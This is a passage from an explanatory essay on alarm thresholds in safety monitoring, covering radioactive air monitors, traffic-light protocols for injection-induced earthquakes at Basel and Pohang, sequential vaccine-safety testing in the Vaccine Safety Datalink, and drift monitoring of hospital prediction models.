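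The filter also collects the decay products of radon, a natural radioactive gas whose level changes with the weather and ventilation. If the operator sets the alarm threshold too low, a change in radon alone can trigger the alarm. The NRC advises setting the threshold as low as practical for the work without causing excessive false alarms, and gives more than one a quarter as an example of excessive. The operator therefore decides how many false alarms staff can tolerate and sets the threshold accordingly.

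A monitor that checks its reading every ten minutes, day and night, makes about 13,100 checks in a 13-week quarter. To average one false alarm a quarter, the chance of a false alarm at each check must be about 1 in 13,100. If the readings vary independently and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the threshold has to be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average background.

The NRC does not specify whether one false alarm a quarter applies to each monitor or to the whole building. If each of 20 monitors gives one false alarm a quarter, staff face 80 a year, or about three every two weeks, and may stop taking them seriously. Limiting the whole building to one a quarter means each monitor can average only one every five years. Under the same assumptions, that raises the threshold from about 3.8 to 4.5 standard deviations, which reduces sensitivity modestly. But radon levels do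 not follow a bell curve, so an operator would need to set the alarm from background readings taken in the room.

An alarm set only to limit false alarms may sound too late. In a room with a lot of radon, the lowest setting that avoids too many false alarms might be 60 DAC-hours, which is more than the exposure that made the monitor necessary. The NRC set no maximum for the alarm setting. To get an earlier warning, the operator would have to move the monitor, reduce the background or buy a better instrument.

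A monitor may also stay silent because it is broken. The NRC therefore recommends that staff expose it to a small radioactive source every week to check that it responds and its alarm sounds. If the response differs from normal by more than 20 percent, they should repair or recalibrate the monitor. A failure could still go unnoticed for up to a week, and the test does not show whether contaminated air would reach the detector.

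### A two-hour leak

Suppose a seal leaks for two hours, and a worker nearby breathes air at 20 DAC the whole time. She takes in 20 × 2 = 40 DAC-hours, or 2 percent of the annual limit. This will not make her ill, but she has received a week's share of the limit in two hours, and the seal may leak again.

If the plant takes a one-hour grab sample once a week, at a random time during its 40 working hours, the sample can begin at any point in the first 39. It overlaps the leak only if it begins during the leak or less than an hour before it, a window of three hours. The chance of an overlap is 3/39, or about 8 percent, so the sample misses the leak about 92 percent of the time. Some overlaps would also be hard to interpret, because a sample that caught only six minutes of the leak would show an average of 2 DAC, a tenth of the true concentration.

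The other arrangements compare as follows, assuming that the samplers are in the right place:

| Arrangement | Chance of detecting the leak | When staff learn of it | Worker's intake by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour grab sample each week | about 8% | after laboratory analysis | 40 DAC-hours |
| Continuous sampling, filter changed weekly | close to 100% | after the end of the week | 40 DAC-hours |
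| Continuous sampling, filter analyzed daily | close to 100% | by the next morning | 40 DAC-hours |
| Continuous monitor with an alarm at 8 DAC-hours | close to 100% | after 24 minutes | 8 DAC-hours |

Only the alarm reduces the worker's exposure to this leak. If she takes two minutes to leave after it sounds, she inhales less than one more DAC-hour. Faster filter analysis helps if the leak happens again. If the seal leaked for two hours every day from Monday onward, she would inhale 200 DAC-hours before anyone analyzed the weekly filter, but only 40 if staff analyzed filters daily and acted on the first result.

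If the seal leaks for two hours once a week, weekly grab samples take 13 weeks on average to catch the leak. By then the worker has taken in 520 DAC-hours, over a quarter of her annual limit.

The weekly filter has a different weakness. It would show an average of 1 DAC for the week, so staff could not tell whether the air had been at 20 DAC for two hours or at 1 DAC for all 40. The dose is the same either way, but someone looking for the leak needs to know which happened. To check whether air exceeds the DAC over a short period, the NRC recommends samples lasting no more than an hour. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* adds that the one-hour figure is guidance rather than a rule and applies only to that purpose.

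### Measuring the air that workers breathe

A sampler that works perfectly can still measure the wrong air, because concentrations in a room can differ by a factor of ten or more between places close together. The NRC therefore advises operators to decide what a sampler is for before choosing its position. A sampler meant to warn of a leak belongs near the likely source, in the path of the airflow, while one meant to measure a worker's intake belongs as close to the worker's nose and mouth as practical. An exhaust duct is usually a poor place to measure what workers inhale, because the air there is diluted.

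Operators can trace the airflow with smoke. They should repeat the test when the layout changes or the seasons alter the ventilation, and check the positions of at least a tenth of their fixed samplers every year.

If workers could inhale substantial amounts of radioactive material and their dose records depend on fixed samplers, the operator should show that those samplers represent the air the workers breathe. One method is to have the workers also wear small samplers on their lapels for at least a week. The intake calculated from the fixed samplers should average more than 70% of the intake calculated from the lapel samplers, and should be more than 50% for every worker.

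Suppose the fixed samplers give 10 DAC-hours for each of four workers, while their lapel samplers give 10, 10, 11 and 22. The ratio of fixed to lapel readings averages about 0.84, which passes. The fourth worker's ratio is 0.45, which fails, because he inhaled more than twice what the fixed sampler indicated. The Army's practice of rating a platoon by its average dose included no such check on individuals. After a failure, the operator should find the cause and correct the intake estimates made since the last successful test, going back up to a year. The criteria guard only against underestimates, because the NRC set no upper limit on the ratio.

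The running total also depends on how staff record small readings. The NRC tells them to record every number, including negative ones (which occur when the count falls below background), and never to replace a number with "below detectable". Suppose a worker takes in two DAC-hours a week and each weekly measurement has a random error of about two. A single reading can't establish that the worker was exposed, but over 50 weeks the true total grows to 100 DAC-hours, while the random error grows only with the square root of the number of readings, to about 14. If staff had entered each weak reading as zero, the recorded total would be zero.

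### The guide today and the proposed change

The NRC reviewed the 1992 guide in May 2017, reported no technical or regulatory issues, and said the guidance still applied as written (*Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, 2017).

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broader change to its radiation rules. Operators must currently stay below the dose limits and also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC wants to remove ALARA from its regulations and guidance and replace it with a "graded approach", in which operators add protective measures as actual or expected doses pass set thresholds. The guide already takes this approach to air monitoring, but it refers to ALARA twice, so the proposal would affect at least its wording. Operators could also choose newer methods of calculating dose, which can change the ALI and DAC values and therefore the concentration at which each step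 applies.

Supporters of the change argue that ALARA sets no point at which an operator has done enough. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared it to a road with a speed limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and costlier, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

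The proposal would also change the period over which some exposures count. The ordinary annual limit for workers would stay at 5 rem, but the NRC would let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their employers took specified precautions, tracked each worker's dose accurately over several years, and kept the total below a multi-year limit. Public comment closed on August 31, 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027.

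## Earthquakes caused by fluid injection: thresholds that fire too late

Pumping fluid into deep rock can cause earthquakes that continue after the pumps stop, and the largest may come last. Stopping the pumps therefore doesn't end the danger as quickly as leaving a contaminated room ends a worker's exposure. Companies inject fluid to release gas from shale (hydraulic fracturing, or fracking), to dispose of waste water, or to open cracks in hot rock so that water can circulate and carry heat to the surface (an enhanced geothermal system). The fluid raises the pressure in the rock, which can make an already strained fault slip.

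Many operators manage this risk with a traffic-light protocol. Injection continues while the earthquakes are small (green). Above one threshold (amber), the operator proceeds with caution, for instance by pumping more slowly. Above a higher threshold (red), the operator stops injecting. Seismometers monitor the site continuously from the start, so the triggers change what the operator does rather than how closely it watches.

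The thresholds are usually magnitudes, and each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The red light varies widely between places. *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* (Verdon and Bommer, 2020) lists red lights for fracking of 0.5 in the UK, 1.0 in Ohio, 2.7 in California and 4.0 around Fox Creek in Alberta.

### Basel, December 2006

In Basel, Switzerland, a private consortium planned to produce heat and electricity from hot rock about 5 kilometers below the city. It adapted its alarm system from the first traffic-light protocol, which Bommer and colleagues had designed for a geothermal project at Berlín, El Salvador. Basel's version had four levels (green, yellow, orange and red), each with thresholds for magnitude and peak ground velocity, the fastest the ground moves as it shakes. The velocity thresholds were much lower than those in El Salvador, so it is hard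 to blame the failure that followed on carelessly chosen thresholds.

*Ground motion and macroseismic intensities of a seismic event related to geothermal reservoir stimulation* (Ripperger, Kästli and colleagues, 2009) reports that injection began on December 2. On December 8, an earthquake of magnitude 2.7 led the operator to reduce the injection rate and then stop injecting. Later that day, at 16:48 UTC, an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck close to the well.

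People felt it across the Basel area. Of the 865 reports that the Swiss Seismological Service collected, 40 mentioned slight damage such as hairline cracks or fallen plaster. The consortium then invited claims and received more than 2,000 reports of damaged buildings, about 900 of them from the city. Ripperger and colleagues put the compensation at several million euros. The earthquakes became less frequent, but there were three more above magnitude 3 by February 2007, according to the Swiss Seismological Service's report to the canton (Wiemer, Tormann and colleagues, 2017), and the project never resumed.

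The readings from Basel also show why many protocols rely on magnitude, although ground velocity is closer to what damages a house. A station 0.1 kilometers from the epicenter (the point on the surface above the earthquake) recorded 0.49 centimeters per second, while one 2.1 kilometers away recorded 1.39. An operator with only the nearer instrument would have underestimated the strongest shaking by almost two thirds. Magnitude doesn't depend on one well-placed instrument, and seismologists can calculate it quickly even if a station fails. High ground velocity also doesn't always cause damage. At Berlín, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake, which also came after pumping had stopped, exceeded the red-light velocity, but nobody reported any damage.

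### Pohang, November 2017

On November 15, 2017, an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 hit the South Korean city of Pohang. It injured dozens of people and forced more than 1,700 into emergency housing, according to Stanford University. A geothermal project near the epicenter had injected water at high pressure through two wells about 4 kilometers deep. It last injected water in September, about two months before the earthquake.

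That delay made the cause harder to establish. Grigoli, López-Comino and colleagues at first treated a human cause as possible. Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues (2019), in *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5) by enhanced geothermal system stimulation*, later examined the well data, the geology and the earlier small earthquakes, and concluded that injection into one of the wells had activated a previously unmapped fault. The site's history supports this conclusion. *An In-Depth Seismological Analysis Revealing a Causal Link Between the 2017 MW 5.5 Pohang Earthquake and EGS Project* examines ten years of records and finds no earthquakes near the site before November 2015, when the project lost a large quantity of heavy drilling mud underground.

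Pohang had a traffic-light protocol with a red light at magnitude 2.0. An earthquake of magnitude 3.2 exceeded that threshold in April 2017, and the operator injected again in August and September. The disastrous earthquake in November released nearly 3,000 times as much energy as the one in April.

### Why the hazard outlasts the pumping

When the pumps stop, the water already underground is still at high pressure. It continues to spread through cracks and can reach parts of a fault that had not yet slipped. Mignan (2018), in *Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections*, uses a simple model of this process. During injection, the expected rate of earthquakes of at least magnitude *m* is proportional to the flow rate *Q*:

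*λ* = 10^(*a* − *bm*) × *Q*.

After injection stops, the rate decays exponentially from its last value:

*λ* = 10^(*a* − *bm*) × *Q*_stop × e^(−*s*/*τ*).

Here *a* describes how readily the rock responds to injection, *b* sets how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones, *s* is the time since pumping stopped, and *τ* sets how slowly the activity dies away. When *b* is 1, a common value, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude.

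The number of earthquakes still to come is the area under the decay curve, which equals the rate at the moment of stopping multiplied by *τ*. Suppose an operator pumps at a constant rate for six days and *τ* is 1.2 days. There will then be 1.2/6, or 20 percent, as many earthquakes after the stop as during injection. If the operator had been increasing the flow and stopped when the flow was twice its average, there would be 40 percent as many.

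Most of these late earthquakes are small, but any of them could be the largest. If there are 20 late earthquakes for every 100 earlier ones, and their sizes follow the same distribution, the chance that the largest of all comes late is 20/120, or about 17 percent. The chance that a late earthquake exceeds every earlier one by at least a full unit of magnitude is about 2 percent. Under this model, the rise of 0.7 at Basel after the operator began to cut back would be unusual but not extraordinary. The model probably understates the danger at geothermal sites, since Verdon and Bommer note that the largest earthquake at many of them came after pumping had stopped.

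The model also treats large earthquakes as rarer versions of small ones. An earthquake's maximum size depends partly on the size of the fault the pressure reaches and the strain already stored there. A few small earthquakes may not reveal either, and at Pohang nobody had mapped the fault.

Researchers disagree about how much warning a sequence of small earthquakes gives. One view is that injection determines how many earthquakes occur, while natural forces determine their sizes, so the largest could come at any point, even first. If so, a traffic light would be of little use. Verdon and Bommer tested this on 24 fracking sequences and found that the largest earthquake came in the later part of 17 of them, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. This suggests that magnitudes tend to grow as injection continues, but 24 sequences are too few to settle the question.

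### The decision to start again

Pohang's protocol triggered a warning in April, and the disaster followed after the operator resumed injection. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Preston New Road in northwest England, where Cuadrilla was fracking for gas. UK rules required a pause of at least 18 hours after an earthquake of magnitude 0.5 during pumping. On August 21, 2019, a magnitude 1.6 earthquake occurred. Cuadrilla injected again on August 23, and on August 26, three days after injection ended, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake shook nearby towns.

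Earthquakes become less frequent during a pause in injection, which can make a site look safe. Verdon and Bommer conclude from these two sites that a fault activated by injection may remain easy to reactivate for a long time. When pumping resumes, magnitudes continue to rise from where they were instead of starting low again. Letting fluid flow back out of the well might relieve the fault, but Verdon and Bommer knew of no study that had shown this. A sound rule for resuming would therefore need evidence about the fault itself in addition to a quiet period.

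The UK's rules were even milder for earthquakes that occurred while nobody was pumping. According to Drill or Drop (2018), a British news site, Cuadrilla's plan required it to check the well and report to the regulators if such an earthquake reached magnitude 0.5. If the ground had moved faster than 15 millimeters per second, Cuadrilla also had to take steps to reduce the risk. It could then restart pumping.

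The total volume injected is a form of cumulative exposure. Some researchers think it limits how large an earthquake can get, while others think it affects only the number of earthquakes. Even if the latter are right, a larger total gives more chances of a large earthquake. Traffic-light systems based on the latest magnitude don't take this total into account.

The effects of shaking on buildings can also accumulate. The Berlín protocol's designers wanted to lower its thresholds as total shaking grew, but they lacked the data to decide how quickly. The British standard for blasting has a simpler rule. It sets a tolerable level of vibration for up to three blasts a day, and lowers that level by a quarter for five blasts and by almost half for ten.

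### Working back from the largest tolerable earthquake

To prevent an earthquake of a certain size, an operator has to stop injecting while earthquakes are still well below that size. Verdon and Bommer estimated the necessary margin from 35 cases of earthquakes caused by fracking. For each case, they measured the largest jump, meaning how far one earthquake exceeded the largest before it, and any further rise in the maximum magnitude after injection ended.

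| Increase in magnitude | Cases by largest jump | Cases by rise after injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Up to 1 unit | 60% | 17% |
| 1 to 2 units | 23% | 9% |
| More than 2 units | 11% | none |
| No earlier earthquakes detected | 6% | – |

The largest confirmed jump was 2.7 magnitude units, and the largest rise after injection was 1.6. No case combined a large jump with a large later rise. Verdon and Bommer therefore recommend setting the red light 2 to 2.5 units below the magnitude to be avoided. To prevent a magnitude 4 earthquake, which may lightly damage some wooden houses, an operator would stop injecting at magnitude 1.5 to 2.0. By the same reasoning, Fox Creek's red light of 4.0 gives reasonable protection only against earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more.

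Researchers seldom publish studies of wells that caused no trouble, so the sample leans towards bad outcomes and the margin may be larger than most wells need. But the sample covers only fracking, which usually lasts days or weeks. The longest wait between the end of injection and the largest earthquake was 23 days. If the operator of the Pohang geothermal site had used this figure to decide when to stop monitoring, it would have stopped about five weeks before the earthquake there.

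Pohang poses another problem for the new method, which would have set a less cautious threshold than the project did. To avoid a magnitude 5.5 earthquake, the method would recommend a red light at 3.0 to 3.5, well above the project's 2.0. A threshold below 2.0 would have made no difference unless the operator had also refused to resume injection.

The magnitude to avoid depends on how many people live nearby. *Risk-Informed Recommendations for Managing Hydraulic Fracturing Induced Seismicity via Traffic Light Protocols* (2020) combines forecasts of the largest earthquake with population density, how much the local ground amplifies shaking, and the levels of shaking that people notice or that damage buildings. Ryan Schultz, a geophysicist at Stanford, applied this approach to the Eagle Ford shale in Texas with Beroza and Ellsworth. Their red lights ranged from magnitude 2.0 to 5.0 and were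 lower where more people would feel the shaking. The forecast of the largest earthquake affected the results most, and it is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

Other researchers want the thresholds to change during injection. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) argues that fixed thresholds are based mostly on expert judgement and lead operators to act too late, as at Basel. An adaptive traffic light would enter data on each new earthquake and the current flow rate into a model such as Mignan's, forecast the earthquakes likely to follow, and use the forecast to adjust the threshold.

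### Do the new thresholds work better?

The evidence comes mostly from applying the methods to past earthquakes. Verdon and Bommer tested a formula that predicts the next record-breaking earthquake from the jumps between earlier records. It matched the largest earthquake well in most sequences with enough data. Two sequences had too few earlier earthquakes for a forecast, and at Red Deer in Alberta the formula badly underestimated a jump to magnitude 4.2. The formula never predicts a jump more than twice as large as the biggest so far, so it is least reliable for unusually large jumps, which operators most need to be warned about.

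Results from working sites don't clearly show whether traffic lights work. A geothermal project in Helsinki set its red light at magnitude 2.1, the level at which its designers expected the first cosmetic damage. The project kept its earthquake risk acceptable, but nobody knows whether this was because of the protocol or the local rock. Fracking in western Canada had caused no earthquake above magnitude 5 by 2020, but Verdon and Bommer caution that the reason could be geology or chance rather than the traffic lights. Clean Air Task Force's *Induced Seismicity and Next-Generation Geothermal* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that supports geothermal energy, still lists the accuracy of adaptive systems as a subject for more research.

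Ripperger and colleagues concluded after Basel that a threshold alarm was not a definitive solution, but Verdon and Bommer defend traffic-light protocols. Bommer helped invent them, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the defence has substance. The protocols are easy to explain to the public and depend little on any model of the rock. The main alternative is to strengthen nearby buildings, which few fracking wells earn enough to justify. Verdon and Bommer also argue that an earthquake above the red light does not prove that a protocol has failed, because the red light marks where to stop, and larger earthquakes can follow. This is fair only if the regulator has chosen the margin beforehand and told residents what to expect, because otherwise almost any outcome could count as a success.

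*Experiences and learnings from induced seismicity regulation in Alberta* shows how a regulator can combine a traffic-light protocol with other duties. After a magnitude 4.4 earthquake near Fox Creek in January 2015, Alberta's regulator required operators there to assess the hazard before fracking, plan how to reduce it, monitor earthquakes and follow the protocol. The area then had two red-light earthquakes in the period reviewed. Assessing the hazard beforehand can help operators avoid a dangerous fault, but no alarm can do that once injection has begun.

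A wider margin means more stops. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, 100 times as many will reach the red light when it is lowered by two units. Each alarm would come from a real earthquake, unlike an air monitor's alarm set off by radon. But about 99 of every 100 earthquakes that reached the new red light would be smaller than the one the operator wanted to avoid, and most of the stops would prove unnecessary.

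In the UK, the cost of stopping fracking became a political dispute. The think tank Bright Blue reported that the government's shale gas commissioner, Natascha Engel, resigned in 2019 in protest at the restrictions on fracking. In Lancashire Business View's *Why Lancashire businesses should be worried about the fracking traffic light system* (2019), the industry group Lancashire For Shale complained that companies had invested relying on an agreement that ministers would no longer honour. Three months later, the magnitude 2.9 earthquake occurred at Preston New Road, and the government then imposed a moratorium on fracking.

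## Vaccine safety and clinical AI: alarms that count cases as they accumulate

A seismometer can detect a single earthquake above the red-light threshold. Harm from a vaccine is harder to recognise, because the illnesses a vaccine might cause also occur without it. If a child has a seizure a week after an injection, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the vaccine caused it. Researchers therefore count the cases among vaccinated people and compare the total with the number they would expect without the vaccine. They repeat the comparison every week as records come in, so they need a rule for how large an excess should raise an alarm.

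Hospitals that use AI to predict which patients will get worse have a similar problem. Even a good model makes mistakes, and the hospital has to notice when it makes more than usual.

### Why weekly testing causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test assumes that researchers analyze their data once, at the end of the study. At the usual 5 percent level, a harmless vaccine then has a 5 percent chance of looking harmful. If researchers repeat the test every week as cases accumulate, the chance is much higher, because the count varies randomly around its expected value and each test may catch it at a high point.

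For a rare illness, the ordinary test would raise an alarm if the first case appeared before 0.05 cases were expected, the second before 0.36, the third before 0.82, the fourth before 1.37 or the fifth before 1.97. Each of these has a 5 percent chance of happening with a harmless vaccine. They can happen together but don't always, so the chance of at least one is about 14 percent by the time two cases are expected, and it keeps rising after that. For measurements with bell-curve errors, checking 50 times at even intervals raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 32 percent, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is certain.

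A sequential test sets a higher threshold so that the chance of ever crossing it during monitoring stays at 5 percent.

### From Wald's test to the vaccine version

Abraham Wald developed the first such test, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The user picks two possibilities, for instance that the illness occurs at its normal rate or at twice that rate. After each new observation, the user divides the probability of the data so far under the second possibility by their probability under the first. If this ratio rises above an upper limit, the test raises an alarm. If it falls below a lower limit, the user concludes that there is no such increase. Between the limits, monitoring continues. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real increase, the limits are approximately 16 and 0.21.

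When *c* cases have occurred and *m* were expected, the ratio for a risk *R* times the normal one is

*R*^*c* × e^(−(*R* − 1)*m*).

Suppose that 11 cases have occurred when 4 were expected, which is 2.75 times the normal rate. If the user chose to test for a doubling of risk (*R* = 2), the likelihood ratio is about 37 and the test raises an alarm. With *R* = 1.2, the ratio is 3.3 and monitoring continues. With *R* = 10, the ratio is about 0.00002 and monitoring ends with the vaccine declared safe. The data do fit the normal rate much better than a tenfold risk, which would have produced about 40 cases, but declaring the vaccine safe would be dangerous because the observed rate is still well above normal.

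This difficulty came up in practice. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that he and his colleagues tested a new combination vaccine for both a 20 percent increase and a doubling, and got opposite answers. Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, then developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). It doesn't ask the user to guess the size of the increase. It uses the value of *R* that fits the data best, which is *c*/*m*, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

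score = *c* ln(*c*/*m*) − (*c* − *m*).

If *c* is no larger than *m*, the score is zero. With 11 cases observed and 4 expected, the score is 11 × ln 2.75 − 7 = 11.13 − 7 ≈ 4.13.

Because the test picks the value of *R* that makes the vaccine look worst, Wald's limits no longer apply. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact critical values instead. These depend on the planned length of monitoring, measured in expected cases. If researchers plan to stop at 20 expected cases, the critical value is 3.63, so a score of 4.13 raises an alarm. If they plan to continue to 300, the critical value is 4.14, and the same score falls just short. The longer plan allows more looks at the data, so each look has to meet a stricter standard.

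The table shows how many cases each rule requires:

| Cases expected so far | One ordinary test at 5% | MaxSPRT, planned to 20 expected cases | MaxSPRT, planned to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 | 21 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 | 35 |

The protection requires fairly few extra cases. At four expected cases, weekly testing requires two or three more cases than a single test would, and a plan fifteen times as long adds only one more to that.

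The planned limit, fixed before the first dose, is also a stand-down rule: monitoring ends if the expected count reaches the limit without an alarm. With a limit of 20, monitoring detects a true doubling of risk 92 percent of the time, but a 50 percent increase only 45 percent of the time. When it detects a doubling, it does so on average by the time about seven cases would have been expected. Raising the limit to 100 increases the chance of detecting a 50 percent increase to 98 percent. Kulldorff and Silva argue that a long plan is usually worth it because extending a running system costs little. A late alarm is much worse, since the public is already receiving the vaccine.

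With a limit of 20, the basic test can raise an alarm on a single case if it occurs before about 0.01 cases were expected. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three cases improves the test overall. The critical value drops from 3.63 to 3.29, the chance of detecting a doubling rises to 94 percent, and the average alarm comes slightly earlier. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases.

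### Weekly counts from health plans

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with four health plans in 1990. Health plans insure and treat their members, so they have records of who received which vaccine and who later fell ill. HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink* now lists 13 member sites, 11 of which supply electronic health records.

Before the Datalink began weekly monitoring in 2005, early warnings came mainly from a system where doctors and patients could report suspected reactions. Such reports come in quickly, but many reactions go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people received the vaccine, so researchers can't calculate a rate from them.

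Each site in the Datalink prepares a small file every week with the number of people vaccinated and the number with each illness of interest, broken down by age and sex. Patients' individual records stay at the site. Davis says researchers often wanted more detail, and that refusing them was essential to getting the files on time.

The number of doses determines the expected count. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, describe the calculation for a new meningitis vaccine. One concern was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. It normally affects 1.4 people per 100,000 a year, and the researchers counted cases for 42 days after each dose. After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, the expected number was

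1.4/100,000 × 42/365 × 119,972 ≈ 0.19.

No vaccinated person in the Datalink had developed the syndrome. Davis reports that the lack of an alarm reassured federal agencies while worrying reports were coming in from elsewhere, and vaccination continued. But the evidence was weak, because by the rule of three, zero cases against 0.19 expected can't exclude a risk 15 times the normal one. For very rare illnesses, even a system covering millions of people needs years to collect useful evidence.

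The score can also fall. One vaccinated person developed a low platelet count in week 12, when few doses had been given, and the score rose to 1.58. A second case that week would have raised it to 4.45, well over the critical value of 2.86. But the second case came later, and by week 106 the expected count was 0.73, so the score for two cases was only 0.74.

Before relying on the system, researchers tested it on old records of a rotavirus vaccine, introduced in 1998, that had caused intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before the manufacturer withdrew it. MaxSPRT raised an alarm after week 16, in May 1999, roughly when doctors' voluntary reports were first attracting attention. The system would therefore not have discovered the problem any earlier, but it would have confirmed it faster.

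### One real alarm and nine false ones

The Datalink's first confirmed alarm concerned MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Children had previously received the varicella vaccine as a separate injection. In *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, Klein and colleagues (2010) explain that weekly monitoring of six illnesses, including seizures, began in 2007. They based the expected number of seizures on the rates recorded after measles, mumps and rubella vaccination in 2000–2006. The count of seizures crossed the critical value after about 43,000 doses.

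The researchers then checked the alarm against medical records, comparing 43,353 children who had received MMRV with 314,599 who had received the separate injections on the same day. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2008) reported nine seizures with fever per 10,000 MMRV doses in the second week after vaccination, compared with four per 10,000 with separate injections. The monitored children had therefore had roughly 20 extra seizures by the time of the alarm. In February 2008, CDC's advisory committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine.

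Klein and colleagues later studied twice as many doses and put the risk at 1.98 times that of the separate injections, or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Such seizures frighten parents but rarely do lasting harm, so changing the advice was a proportionate response, and the vaccine stayed on the market.

The case shows two sources of delay that weekly testing can't remove. About six months passed between the last of the doses that triggered the alarm and the committee's decision, because someone had to read the records and run the comparison. The alarm also counted seizures over 42 days, although the extra risk was confined to days 7 to 10. In a comparison limited to recent years, the risk was 2.46 times as high during those four days but only 1.44 times as high over the full period. Counting over a longer period than necessary makes an increase harder to detect, but the researchers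 could not have been sure of the right period beforehand.

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) covers three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven illnesses each. There were ten alarms, and after investigation the researchers concluded that nine were spurious. The other, for MMRV, led to a change in policy.

Chance explains only a few of the nine alarms. Five vaccines, each monitored for five to seven illnesses, make 25 to 35 combinations, and a 5 percent false alarm rate for each combination would produce one or two false alarms. Yih and colleagues found other causes, including inaccurate background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, wrong diagnostic codes, and changes over time in how often an illness occurred or how doctors recorded it. A sequential test controls the errors that come from looking repeatedly at random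 variation, but if the expected count is too low, it will eventually raise an alarm about a safe vaccine, and more data will strengthen the false signal.

Changes in recording can reverse a result. In an early trial of the system, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although earlier studies had shown the opposite. Davis attributes the reversal to better data collection by the health plans, which had made recorded seizures more common over the years. Once the researchers corrected for this trend, the result agreed with the earlier studies.

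An alarm in January 2023 took longer to resolve. CDC announced that the Datalink had found a possible excess of ischemic strokes (strokes caused by a blocked artery) among people aged 65 and over in the 21 days after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the excess shrank over eight weeks and met the criteria for an alarm only intermittently. No other monitoring system had detected it. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* reports that US and European drug regulators found no increased risk in their own databases, and a French analysis reached a similar conclusion.

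The alarm may have come from an unusually low stroke rate in the comparison period. The Datalink compared strokes in the first 21 days after the booster with strokes in days 22 to 42, when boosted people seemed to have fewer strokes than people who hadn't had the booster. If each period normally has 50 strokes but the second has only 35, a normal count of 50 in the first will look 43 percent too high. It remains unclear why the later rate was low, so this explanation isn't conclusive.

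### Prediction models in hospitals

A clinical prediction model estimates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or returning to hospital within 90 days. Its accuracy can decline after deployment even if nobody changes the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change that can cause this. The patients may differ from those in the training data, for instance after a hospital starts serving a new area. The condition may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the same signs may come to indicate a different risk, such as after a change in medical practice.

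Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in companies' reporting, so companies may monitor some of the other 91 percent without having reported it. Dolin and colleagues say that clinicians usually check average accuracy by hand from time to time, and that patients may already have been harmed by the time they do.

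They propose running formal tests with stated error rates in stages. The first test checks whether the incoming data have changed. If they have, a second checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin the hospital chose beforehand. The next stage is a search for the patients most affected.

The stages are in this order because labels, the true outcomes used to check predictions, often require a doctor's review or a long wait. A test for changes in the patient population needs only the data the model already receives, so a hospital can run it on every patient at little cost. But it can't detect the third kind of change, in which patients look the same but their data mean something different, and it may raise an alarm over a harmless change.

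The pace of labelling limits how soon a hospital can detect a drop in a model's accuracy. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90 to 85 percent. With a single test at the 5 percent level, the hospital needs about 250 labelled cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. If doctors can label 25 cases a week, that takes ten weeks. If the drop affects only a tenth of patients, a random selection includes two or three of them a week, and reaching 250 takes almost two years. Labelling only patients from the affected group would shorten the wait to ten weeks again, but the hospital would have to know which group to choose.

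Dolin and colleagues therefore argue for tests that make better use of few labels. A program can choose the most informative cases to label, such as those where the model's predictions are least certain. A hospital can also use an earlier outcome in place of a later one, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, although the two may diverge over time.

The case for stated error rates is strong, but the proposal leaves much of the timing problem unsolved. The basic tests compare one batch of data from before deployment with one from after. A hospital that repeated them weekly would get false alarms for the same reason the vaccine researchers did, unless it used sequential versions, which Dolin and colleagues mention only briefly. They also leave out language models, whose answers are harder to mark as right or wrong.

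### Faults that begin later

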